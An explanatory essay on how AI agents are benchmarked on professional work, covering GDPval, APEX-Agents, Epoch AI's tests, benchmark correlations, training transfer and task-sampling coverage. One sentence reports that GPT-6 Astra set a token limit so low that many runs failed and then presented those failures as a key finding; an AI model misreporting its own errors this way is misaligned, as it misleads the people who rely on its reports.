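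For the 220 public tasks, other professionals from the same occupation judged whether the model's work was better than, as good as, or worse than the task writer's. Each model made three attempts at each task, and three people graded each attempt. The graders saw no labels, but the comparison wasn't perfectly blind because Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

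At launch in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model, with work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5 in a little over a year. Models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer.

When OpenAI asked other experts to review comparisons that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. About 29% of the ratings were bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that were catastrophic, a label for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better. These reversals are consistent with the finding that GDPval's experts agree with each other only 71% of the time.

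OpenAI admits substantial limits. The tasks leave out physical work and work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, companies' own software or communication between people. Thirty tasks can't represent an occupation very well, and the public ones cover only 208 of the 1,470 occupational tasks that OpenAI counts in the US Labor Department's database. The requests are also unusually clear. To see how much that helped, OpenAI cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and especially struggled to work out the missing context.

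GDPval's launch results are more than a year old, and later scores may not be comparable with them. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* describes a version with 213 of the public tasks in which a model, Gemini 3 Flash, replaces professionals as the judge.

Newer suites give a better idea of what agents could do in late 2026. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on work that people at Epoch AI do regularly. The 11 tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account, about as much context as a new employee would, and one attempt with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the rubric items. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it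 back for revision if an employee had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others on Epoch's work, and none met the standard for employees.

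Scores are lower still on GDPx, a suite of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12% when the suite came out on November 1, and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% by November 26. Safety filters lower some of the top models' scores by blocking some tasks in fields like biology and cybersecurity. The scores of 47.6%, 65% and 19.3% can't be compared directly, because GDPval's graders judged whether a model's work was as good as one professional's, Epoch scored how much of its rubric the work met, and GDPx is deliberately very hard.

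### Comparisons, checklists and points

APEX-Agents illustrates how much depends on the scoring rule. Each task has between one and ten pass/fail criteria, about four on average. A model judges each criterion, and the agent passes only if it meets them all. Each task would take a person 1.8 hours on average. When the suite came out in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 24.0%, ahead of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

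Suppose an agent meets each of four criteria 70% of the time, independently of the others. It passes the whole task with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. An evaluator could report 70% or 24% for the same work. Mercor's older suite, APEX, reports the average share of criteria met on 400 tasks for bankers, consultants, lawyers and primary care doctors. The 64% for GPT-5 that Foody discussed with Cowen was this kind of average, which is more generous than the share of tasks passed.

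The launch score is a poor baseline for judging progress since January, because Mercor now runs 240 tasks instead of 480, with every model at its maximum reasoning effort. To measure progress, someone would have to run the old and new models on the same version of the suite. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), a comparison of tools for office agents, used a June version of the applications and each model's default effort, and warns that its scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard. It also notes that most of the tasks ask for a written answer, and the rest for a document, spreadsheet or presentation.

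HealthBench Professional, a medical suite that OpenAI released in April 2026, uses a different scoring method. It contains 525 real conversations between clinicians and a version of ChatGPT made for them. In about a third of these, the clinicians deliberately tried to make the model go wrong. A model scores the replies using rubrics written by physicians, and the score is then adjusted for length. According to Mercor, a reply loses 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, and gains points at the same rate if it is shorter. Under this rule, the reply of nearly 11,000 characters about a baby's fever, described earlier, would lose about 26 points.

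With the penalty, padding an answer no longer raises its score, but that model still did poorly with shorter answers. An answer can also still make up for a missing referral with points for less important items. The rule in APEX-Agents prevents this but gives no partial credit. A reasonable compromise is to require anything whose absence would make the work dangerous or useless, and to award points for the rest.

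### Sector, occupation, workflow or company

Sectors are easy to find in economic statistics, but they describe what employers sell, which may have little to do with what their staff do. OpenAI assigned each occupation to the single sector that employs the most people in that occupation. This put customer service representatives under finance and insurance, and pharmacists and private detectives under retail. The online shop with the lamp and the kettle would have to look under finance for the customer service tasks closest to its own.

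Occupations are a better guide to what people do and which experts a builder should hire. But a single occupation still includes very different kinds of work. Harvey LAB, a legal suite, has 1,749 tasks in 24 practice areas. Other suites are narrower. RedlineBench covers only marking up commercial contracts during a negotiation, and Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) covers tax work, with 50 environments and 1,789 files.

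These narrower suites come close to testing a workflow, a series of steps that begins with a request and ends with something somebody uses. A workflow is usually the right unit for a company deciding whether to use an agent, because companies seldom hand over a whole occupation. A law firm wants to know whether the agent can mark up supply contracts, and it can't tell that from the agent's average score across all of a lawyer's work.

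Even a single workflow may differ too much between companies for one suite to cover it. Adarsh Hiremath, who founded Mercor with Foody, gives the example of screening résumés, where a model fails unless it knows what a particular recruiting team wants. In a hypothetical case, one team hiring an operations manager might want somebody who has spent ten years with the same employer, and another might want somebody who has worked at four start-ups, so the same résumé could be right for one team and wrong for the other. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* makes a similar point about email. However well a model writes, it can't answer a message about a job opening if it doesn't know whether the recipient is interested or when they are free.

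Tasks in an industry suite can supply the local facts, which is the best answer to the objection that this argument counts as much against industry suites as against general benchmarks. τ-bench gives the agent the shop's policy and tests whether the agent follows it. A recruitment suite could likewise include the same résumé twice, with briefs from two teams that require opposite decisions. An agent that ignores the brief would get at least one of them wrong. Every recruiting team needs an agent that can follow its brief, so this ability is worth measuring across the industry even though the briefs differ.

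The answer is weaker when a team has never written down what it wants. The suite could supply thirty of the team's past decisions and ask the agent to continue in the same way, but models are still fairly bad at this. Hong and colleagues found that models did worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work. When they gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphic style, it produced a cluttered chart where Epoch's designer had made a simple one.

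A general benchmark can also supply briefs and past decisions, so Hiremath's example gives no reason to prefer an industry suite. The case for one has to rest on knowledge that practitioners in different companies share. Surge AI describes a client, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. The agent correctly answered that on either date she would have lived there recently enough for a tax break that can exempt up to $250,000 of the gain. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027 if the sale were delayed. Any tax adviser in the country could write a criterion requiring that warning, and it would be valid in every firm. Tax work seems to have a lot of this shared knowledge. Résumé screening seems to have rather little, so a recruiter would probably do better to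 choose a model on general results and test it on the company's own cases than to use an industry suite.

### What a company can do with its own failures

Anthropic's guide to evaluations suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. For résumé screening, a company could take 30 applications on which its recruiters overruled the agent and ask two recruiters to judge each one without seeing the earlier decisions. If they disagree, the team has to agree on the right decision before it can count the agent's decision as a mistake. The company should also add about 15 applications that the agent handled correctly. Otherwise, if most of the failures were good candidates whom the agent had rejected, a new version that accepted everybody would score very well.

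The company can then run each failed task twice, once with the original prompt and once with the missing information added, such as the team's preference for people who stay in their jobs. This reverses OpenAI's experiment with shorter prompts. If the agent succeeds with the added information, the company probably needs better instructions and can keep its current model. If the agent fails again, a different model may help, or the company may need people to handle that kind of application.

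Thirty failures are enough to show whether a big change has worked, and the company can add new ones as they happen. But the score is a poor measure of how often the agent succeeds in ordinary use. An agent that passes only 10 of its 30 old failures may still handle 95% of all applications correctly. The set is also unfair to the current model because it consists of cases that this model got wrong, so a rival that is no better overall may well score higher. HealthBench Professional has a similar problem, because OpenAI selected its examples to be hard for OpenAI's models. To choose between models, a company also needs a random sample of ordinary applications.

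This kind of suite also can't show that the recruiters are right. If they have been turning away good people, an agent that passes will turn away the same people. The company could check some decisions against how its hires turned out, but it will learn little about the candidates it rejected.

Epoch's experience suggests that even a very small private suite can affect what an organisation does. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their suite because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

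### What a task costs

Experts' time is usually the biggest expense. On GDPval's public tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to produce the work, which comes to $361 at the median wage for each occupation. Experienced people charge more. At the $150 an hour that Foody mentions, the same work costs about $1,000 before anyone writes a rubric or reviews the task, so his price of $2,000 for a legal task isn't surprising. At that price, the 60 tasks for corporate lawyers would cost $120,000, plus the cost of any software the builder has to copy. Tasks in GDPval's full set range from about $9 of a professional's time to about $32,000 for 605 hours of work.

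Expert grading can soon cost as much as writing the tasks. In GDPval, a professional's first review of a model's work on a task took 109 minutes and cost $86 on average. If the builder of the lawyers' suite tested eight models, with three attempts at each of the 60 tasks, reviewing the 1,440 pieces of work at that rate would cost about $124,000. Cost is presumably why a model grades the work in all six suites that Mercor lists under professional work.

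On the same figures, the saving-per-case formula given earlier means an agent has to succeed on about 24% of tasks ($86 ÷ $361) before it saves money. GPT-5, with a win rate of 39.0%, saved about $54 a task, or 15%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, would have added about $41 to the cost of each task. OpenAI also reported that models could complete these tasks about 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, but that comparison leaves out the time people spend checking and repairing the work. The 15% saving is also a rough figure, because it counts every output that lost a comparison as work somebody has to redo, when much of it was usable, and ignores the cost of a catastrophic mistake.

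### Work done with other people

The biggest gap in these suites is work that people do with each other. Foody's rough guess was that it makes up most of people's tasks but about 1% of evaluations. In GDPval, for example, five of the 44 occupations are first-line supervisors, of police, factory workers, office staff and two kinds of sales staff. Much of their job is dealing with the people they supervise, but GDPval can test only the documents and other files they produce. A model could match supervisors on every GDPval task and still be unable to do much of the job.

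APEX-Agents includes email and chat, so it can test whether an agent can find what colleagues have written. Testing whether the agent asks a colleague the right question at the right moment also requires somebody who can answer. Customer service suites use simulated customers for this. Customers are easier to imitate than clients or opposing lawyers because they usually want one definite thing. RedlineBench tests real negotiating work, but only the written part. Its 140 tasks belong to three contract negotiations with several rounds each, and the agent has to return a Word document with tracked changes and comments.

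Leaving out interactions with people also removes the decision about which task to do. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may need to talk to a client before concluding that a legal brief is the right way to help. In GDPval, the model starts with the request for the brief, after that conversation would have taken place. Simulating the conversation well would be expensive, and the simulated client would make mistakes. A cheaper improvement is to publish next to the score the share of working hours that the tasks cover. For the lawyers' suite without calls and meetings, that share would be 75%.

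## Whether ability in one industry predicts ability in another

A law firm could avoid spending $120,000 on a sixty-task legal suite by using the model with the best general scores. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on nearly all of them, the firm can use those scores, which somebody else has already paid for, to learn most of what it would learn from a legal suite. This is a serious objection to industry suites, and much of the evidence on benchmark scores supports it.

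### How closely benchmark scores move together

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models tested on several of them, and gives a model a higher score for doing well on the harder ones.

Such an index makes sense only if the benchmarks rank models in mostly the same order, and they do. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was only a little higher for two benchmarks from the same category, such as maths or coding (0.79), than for two from different categories (0.68). The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the individual benchmarks, although the lowest was 0.46. Some of that correlation is automatic, because Epoch AI calculates the index from those same benchmarks.

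Principal component analysis is another way to measure the agreement. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied it to 96 model configurations (each a model at one reasoning setting) with scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks. The best weighted sum accounted for 79% of the variation. If the twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the best sum would rarely account for more than 15%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both studies took their scores from the company Artificial Analysis, so the second isn't really independent confirmation of the first.

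Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a smaller share, about half. It used a wider range of benchmarks, including video and computer use, and filled in missing scores with estimates. Researchers also disagree about how many smaller factors there are besides the main one. Earlier studies that Zhu cites found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60, and the number depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor counts.

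Much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones, since almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the main factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with only 96 configurations a drop of that size could be chance. Agreement that comes from release dates doesn't help a firm choose between models released in the same month.

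### Which model, how good, and where it fails

The law firm has to decide which model to use, whether that model is good enough, and which tasks not to give it. A general index helps mainly with choosing the model.

Suppose that, across many models, the index has a correlation of 0.9 with scores on a legal suite, and that scores on the suite have a standard deviation of 15 points. The index then accounts for 81% of the variation in legal scores, and the rest leaves an error of:

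√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44 standard deviations, or about 6.5 points

About 95% of models will score within two such errors, roughly 13 points, of the score the index predicts. A model with a predicted score of 70% could well score 57% or 83%. At 83% the firm might use the model for most contracts, but at 57% it might not use the model at all.

The correlation of 0.9 is invented, but it is close to what Zhu found. Four of the twelve benchmarks in the study imitate paid work or the use of software tools: GDPval, two successors to τ-bench, and a suite of command-line tasks. Zhu predicted each of them from a model's average score on the other eleven. The average accounted for 77% of the variation, with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. Replacing the average with three separate factors cut the error to 0.43, but the three factors did worse than the average when Zhu used a statistical model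 based on decision trees. The work benchmarks also didn't form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had set in advance. These results suggest that a general index misses a small part of what the work benchmarks measure.

Individual models can still score far from their predictions. Even with three factors, Grok 4.3 with reasoning turned off scored more than a standard deviation higher on GDPval than Zhu's method predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was among the models that scored clearly lower than predicted.

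In the legal example, the index is good at ruling out weak models. If it predicts that one model will beat another by 20 points on the legal suite, the order will be wrong only about 2% of the time. But most firms are choosing between close competitors, and when the predicted gap is 5 points, the order will be wrong about 29% of the time. Suppose the models on a firm's shortlist vary only a third as much on the index as models in general. Their predicted legal scores then have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, less than the 6.5 points of error, and the correlation falls from 0.9 among models in general to about 0.57 within the shortlist.

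A small legal suite is also unreliable for choosing between agents of similar ability. An agent that would succeed on 70% of all the firm's work could easily score 12 points higher or lower on sixty tasks by luck, so its score is about as uncertain as the prediction from the index. Even with larger suites, it is hard to separate the best models. Mercor's *Frontier data for frontier AI* gives the top three scores on APEX-Agents as 84.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon, 82.4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 80.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, each with a margin of error of more than four points. So a firm that wants a suite only to pick the best of three leading models may be wasting its money.

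The firm can't use a correlation to decide whether a model is good enough, because a correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores. If every model scored 40 points lower on the legal suite, the suite's correlation with the index would be the same. Fable 5.2 scored 80.1% on APEX-Agents, but neither it nor any other model met Epoch AI's standard for employees when Epoch tested models on its own work in November. The firm would need to know whether its contract work is more like the tasks in APEX-Agents or those in Epoch's test.

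For each benchmark in its data, Epoch AI fits a curve that converts a model's index into an expected score. This works only after somebody has built the benchmark and run some models on it, so it can't replace a legal suite, but it could make one cheaper to use. A firm might run its suite on ten models, fit a curve, and estimate each new model's score from its index, running the full suite again only when the estimate is close to the score the firm requires. The estimates would be wrong for any model trained unusually heavily on legal work, or hardly at all.

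The index can't show which tasks to keep away from an agent, because it gives each model only one number. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often coding agents finished tasks for the company's researchers without human help. Between August and mid-October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). With equal numbers of both tasks, the average would be 52%. Anyone who relied on that average would check the monitoring more than necessary and the serving code too little.

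These rates cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they may hand over harder tasks of one kind than of the other. The gap is also consistent with a common factor. Writing serving code may be harder than watching a training run, and a better model may improve at both.

The gap is as much a problem for industry suites as for general indexes. Both tasks belong to AI research at a single company, so an AI research suite that reported only an average would also hide the difference.

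### Differences between occupations

If only general ability mattered, benchmarks for different occupations would all rank models in the same order. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) found nearly this pattern in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They sorted questions people had asked chatbots into 143 work activities, such as writing computer code or developing teaching materials, and used a model to judge ten models' answers. The ranking was much the same in most activities. In 37 activities, one model was clearly ahead of the rest, and in 35 of those it was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The choice of judge may partly explain this consistency, since a judge that generally favors one model's style will rank that model first in every activity.

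The gap between models differed more from one activity to another. It was widest for instructing or advising people and narrowest for checking things or keeping records. The choice among these models may therefore not matter much to an employer that wants an agent for record keeping.

Wan and colleagues also had models write benchmarks for 43 of the occupations in GDPval. They estimate that the questions cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's. Models' scores on each occupation's benchmark had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with their GDPval scores for the same occupation. In most comparisons, the occupation's own benchmark predicted GDPval scores at least as well as a general one did, which is some evidence that occupations differ in ways a general benchmark misses. But with only ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation could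 reflect a true figure anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9.

*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) reports what looks like much stronger evidence of differences. Its 480 multiple-choice questions cover 116 occupations and are based on documents from regulators, licensing bodies and professional associations. One question for vets is about the permitted concentration of anaesthetic gas. GPT-5.4 answered 60.3% of the questions correctly, but none of those for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens. An employer of actuaries who saw only the overall score would seem to be badly misled.

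There are only about four questions per occupation, though. A model that misses 40% of questions at random will miss all four about 2.6% of the time (0.4⁴). Across 116 occupations, we would therefore expect about three scores of zero even if the model is equally good at every occupation. Krishnan and colleagues name three, and warn that results for occupations with so few questions are exploratory.

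The results for larger groups are more convincing. The best models correctly answered 78% to 80% of the 52 questions for healthcare practitioners, but only 36% to 43% of those for office and administrative support. Even this gap may not matter much to someone using an agent, because many of the hard questions ask for facts that an agent could look up. One asks about an airline's boarding pay for flight attendants when passengers leave a delayed flight and board again, which is covered in a union agreement available online. With web search, the best models' overall scores rose to between 78% and 80%.

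The ranking of models again hardly depended on the kind of test. Krishnan and colleagues compared results on their multiple-choice questions, which cover topics such as gas limits and boarding pay, with results on GDPval, whose tasks include legal briefs and nursing care plans. The rank correlation was 0.90 for the five models tested on both, and 0.92 for eleven models on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval.

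Psychologists who study hiring have also been misled by small samples. For decades they saw the same test predict job performance well at one employer and badly at another, and many concluded that every employer had to validate its tests separately for each job. In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter showed that small samples could explain much of this variation. If a test's true correlation with performance is 0.3 in every job, for example, studies of 50 workers each will produce estimates from about 0.05 to 0.55, so the test will seem to predict performance better in some jobs than in others.

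Schmidt and Hunter argued that tests of general mental ability predict performance in almost every job, and in 1998 they put the average correlation at 0.51. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired, who vary less than applicants do, so researchers adjust their correlations upward, and Sackett's team found that earlier researchers had often adjusted too much. The new estimate is lower than those for structured interviews (0.42) and job knowledge tests (0.40), which employers usually design for a particular job.

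These psychologists were writing about people, so their work applies to AI models only by analogy, and developers can train a model for a test far more intensively than any applicant can prepare. Still, the history gives us reason to distrust claims, based on a handful of tasks, that an industry is special, as well as claims that employers need to measure only general ability.

### Training on one industry's tasks and testing on another's

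Correlations also don't show why scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possible reasons. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, they have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

Agents for a neglected industry will improve along with everyone else's in a deep world, but in a contingent world they will improve only if somebody writes training tasks for that industry. A rising index may then hide a lack of such tasks.

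Epoch AI found slight evidence for the contingent world. The second component in its analysis was barely significant and mostly separated Claude models from the rest. Claude models from 2024 and 2025 were comparatively good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't extend to vision or advanced maths.

A more direct test is to train a model on some industries and test it on others. Mercor's results with GLM-4.7, the open model mentioned earlier, come close to this. *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents* (Foody, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Applied Compute trained the model on almost 2,000 of Mercor's tasks from law, consulting and corporate finance (Foody's figure in his talk was 1,800). In an earlier run on 874 tasks, Mercor (2026) started from the previous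 version, GLM-4.6, which passed only 3.8% of APEX-Agents.

In *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, Robinson (2026) of Mercor describes APEX-Agents as held out from the training, so the model hadn't simply memorised the test. Robinson then ran the trained model on three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-4.7 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents, corporate law | Legal tasks in a simulated workplace | 4.7% | 26.6% |
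| GDPval | Work from 44 occupations | 55.0% | 62.7% |
| Toolathalon | Multi-step work across 32 applications | 26.5% | 34.6% |
| APEX | Professional tasks with the right files supplied | 52.5% | 58.2% |

The results support Foody's view that experts' tasks are valuable. They also show that scores on general indexes can barely change when a developer trains a model to do one kind of work better. The trained model rose from 17th to 4th on APEX-Agents, but its scores on two academic benchmarks, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, changed by about a point or less, within the range of chance. A buyer who looked only at those two benchmarks would have seen no improvement. General scores do predict work scores well across models that developers have trained in broadly similar ways.

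But the same results weaken the claim that each industry needs its own training data. Medicine was the APEX field where the trained model did best against its rivals, coming fourth with 64.8%, although none of its training tasks were medical. In one case, GLM-4.7 recommended the right categories of tests but left out some of the veins to scan and didn't mention biopsies. The trained model included those details and got a perfect score. Robinson concludes that the model had learned good working habits, such as checking intermediate results and revising its work when a check fails.

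The changes on APEX-Agents also look more like better working habits than legal knowledge. GLM-4.7 often failed to read the right documents and repeated tool calls that didn't work. It ran code in 19% of its attempts and needed 72 steps on average, while the trained model ran code in 98% and needed 43 steps. An agent in almost any office would benefit from learning these habits. Foody's argument for industry suites depends on knowledge that only practitioners have, and it isn't clear how much of that the model learned.

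The transfer may be smaller than these results suggest. Mercor sells the kind of tasks it was testing. The GDPval result comes from a single run, and if Robinson used the 220 public tasks, chance could account for a good part of the 7.7 points. The trained model's final answers on APEX-Agents were about three times as long as GLM-4.7's, partly because GLM-4.7 often replied only that it couldn't find the files. If the trained model's medical answers were also longer, it may have collected more points for that reason, like the small medical model described earlier. APEX's finance score also fell slightly, by an amount chance could explain, even though finance was one of the fields in the training set.

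All the tasks in these benchmarks are also done on a computer, and most involve reading files and writing something up. Habits learned from working on contracts may carry over to a diagnostic report but not to a negotiation or a phone call with an angry customer.

Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) reports even larger improvements with a bigger open model, and Mercor has published the training script, so others can check at least part of these results. A cleaner test would be to train one copy of a model on 900 legal tasks and another on 900 medical tasks, then test both on medicine. If the legal copy did nearly as well, hospitals could save most of what they would spend on medical training tasks.

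The progress of the leading models doesn't settle whether ability in one industry predicts ability in another. General-purpose models now score far higher on APEX-Agents than the trained GLM-4.7 did in February, when it ranked first in corporate law, though the set of tasks has changed since then. The higher scores could come from general improvement, or they could be because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all Mercor customers, bought training tasks much like the ones in the benchmark.

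If skills transfer well, the case for separate training data in each industry weakens, but much of the case for separate tests remains. Robinson could find that legal and financial tasks had improved a model's medical work only because doctors had already written medical tasks to test it on.

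## Homogeneous and heterogeneous work

Nobody can build tests for every industry at once, so one proposal is to start with homogeneous work, whose cases fall into a few recurring kinds, and leave heterogeneous work, whose cases fall into very many kinds, until later. The main reason is that a small sample of tasks represents homogeneous work better. For example, fifty tasks can represent a refund desk fairly well but will leave out much of what a law firm does.

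### What counts as the same kind of case

For testing, two cases are the same kind if an agent that can handle one can nearly always handle the other. Refunds for a lamp and a toaster are the same kind if both customers ask within the shop's 30-day return window. If the lamp arrived broken and the customer has already thrown it away, the refund is a different kind, because the agent has to decide what counts as proof.

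How homogeneous the work is depends on how many kinds it contains and how evenly the cases are spread among them. It can be measured exactly as the share of the work that belongs to kinds missing from a random sample of a given size. By this measure, the same work can be homogeneous for a suite of 5,000 tasks and heterogeneous for a suite of 50.

A builder can't know in advance whether success on one case implies success on another, so they need some other way to judge whether two cases are of the same kind. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) compares the ordered lists of tools that correct solutions call. For the lamp, the list might be: find the customer, read the order, search the policy, issue the refund. Replacing one flight search with a similar one adds 0.33 to the distance between two lists, while replacing a tool that reads data with one that changes it adds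 1. This distance is easy to compute, but the lists leave out what the agent has to decide. Refunding a customer who plainly qualifies may take the same tool calls as refunding one who qualifies only under an obscure exception.

Homogeneous work can be hard. Factoring 1,024-bit numbers is very homogeneous, since every case is the same problem with different digits, but each one takes an enormous amount of computing. Homogeneous work can also take a long time. Transcribing a court hearing can take all day, and transcribing the next one will be much the same. Heterogeneous work can consist of short tasks, since a librarian at an enquiry desk may answer forty unrelated questions in an afternoon.

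How easily work can be verified is also separate from how varied it is. A new theorem may need a new idea to prove, yet a program can check the proof if it is written in a formal language. Foody divides work by verifiability, with chess, maths and code at the objective end and investment memos, legal briefs and therapy at the subjective end. That division is a poor guide to variety, because maths problems differ from each other at least as much as investment memos do.

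Work can be routine and still heterogeneous. An assistant may book business travel every week following the same steps, but a strike disrupts one trip, one traveller's passport expires too soon, and another traveller has to bring medical equipment on board.

### How much of the work a sample misses

Suppose a builder draws n tasks at random from past cases, and kind i makes up a share pᵢ of the work. One draw misses kind i with probability 1 − pᵢ, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Multiplying this by the kind's share of the work, and adding up over all kinds, gives the share of the work that the sample misses on average:

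expected missed share = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

If an industry's work consists of ten equally common kinds, a random sample of 50 tasks will leave out kinds that make up, on average, 0.9⁵⁰ or about 0.5% of the work, but if there are 1,000 kinds, that share rises to 0.999⁵⁰ or about 95%.

Some kinds of work are usually more common than others. *Improving IT Support by Enhancing Incident Management Process with Multi-modal Analysis* (Mandal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes an IBM system that routes IT support tickets and recommends fixes. Frequent categories with a well-known fix typically account for 75% to 80% of tickets, and the rest are spread across many rare categories.

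A simple model of a long tail has 1,000 kinds of work, where the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. The most common kind then makes up 13% of the work and the rarest about 0.01%. A random sample of 50 tasks would include about 36 of the kinds, and the kinds it missed would make up 59% of the work.

| Work | Missed by 50 tasks | Missed by 500 | Missed by 5,000 |
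|---|---|---|---|
| 10 equally common kinds | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 kinds, one making up 82% of cases and the others 2% each | 6.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1,000 equally common kinds | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 kinds with a long tail | 59% | 29% | 5% |

When there are far more kinds of work than tasks in the sample, having some kinds be more common than others improves coverage, because the common kinds make up much of the work. It reduces coverage once the sample is large enough that it would catch every kind if all were equally common. In the long-tailed example, reducing the missed share of work to 5% takes 5,000 tasks, which would cost $10 million at the $2,000 Foody quoted for a legal task.

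Berend and Kontorovich (2011) prove in *The Missing Mass Problem* that with m kinds and n tasks, where n is greater than m, the expected missed share is at most m ÷ (2.718 × n). For ten kinds and 50 tasks, that is 7.4%. The limit holds however common or rare each kind is, so a builder who is sure there are only ten kinds can use it without knowing how often each occurs.

Few builders can be that sure, but they can estimate the missed share from their sample. They divide the number of tasks that are the only one of their kind by the total number of tasks. If 30 of 50 tasks are one-offs, about 60% of the work probably belongs to kinds the suite doesn't contain yet. Alan Turing helped develop this estimate, and ecologists use similar methods to judge how many species they haven't found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzers, programs that look for software flaws by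 trying huge numbers of generated inputs. In 8.2 months of runs on six programs, the rare behaviours already seen gave reasonably accurate estimates of what remained unseen.

*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) explains that the estimate's percentage error shrinks with more data when the tail is long, but not for every distribution. It also explains that no other method works for every distribution. This is less of a problem for a builder, who needs the estimate most when the tail is long.

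A large number of tasks doesn't guarantee variety. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) matches agent benchmarks to the domains and skills of human work. Together the benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks but cover only 56.5% of the domains, and GDPval has the widest coverage despite being relatively small. To save money, the study drew tasks from each benchmark in batches of five until coverage almost stopped growing. That worked well for shrinking an existing benchmark, but a builder sampling live work should be wary of stopping after one batch that adds nothing. In the long-tailed example, after 500 tasks, the next five have an 18% chance of adding no new kind of work even though 29% of the work is still missing.

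### What happens to the kinds left out

A suite that misses 95% of the work can still give a fair estimate of an agent's overall success rate if its tasks are a random sample. If an agent would succeed on 70% of all cases, its expected score on the sample is 70%, and the margin of error for a given sample size is the same whether the work has ten kinds or 1,000.

Varied work becomes a problem when a developer uses the suite to improve the agent. Suppose the agent always succeeds on 70% of the kinds of task and always fails on the rest, and the developer fixes every failure the 50 tasks reveal. The agent now scores 100% on the suite. If the work has ten equally common kinds, its real success rate is about 99.8%. With 1,000 equally common kinds it is 71%, and with the long tail it is 82%. A company that used the suite to decide which cases to give the agent would have the same problem, since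 it would have no results for most kinds.

The problem is smaller if fixes carry over to other kinds of failure. If they also removed half of the failures in kinds the developer never saw, the real success rate would be 86% with 1,000 equally common kinds and 91% with the long tail. Mercor's model improved on medical tasks after training on law and finance, which suggests that some fixes do carry over, but a fix that teaches an agent a shop's rule on clearance items probably won't help with anything else.

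The test still needs variety, though, to check whether transfer happened. On 1Password's *Zero-Shot Learning* podcast, Hiremath said he usually prefers testing a broad set of cases to aiming for confidence on a narrow slice. He said models can now generalise if they have the right software around them, but a company needs a broad sample to know whether they have done so. The developer with 50 tasks could check this by setting aside whole kinds of task, fixing the agent's failures on the others, and seeing whether it improves on the kinds it never practised.

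### Exceptions and known methods

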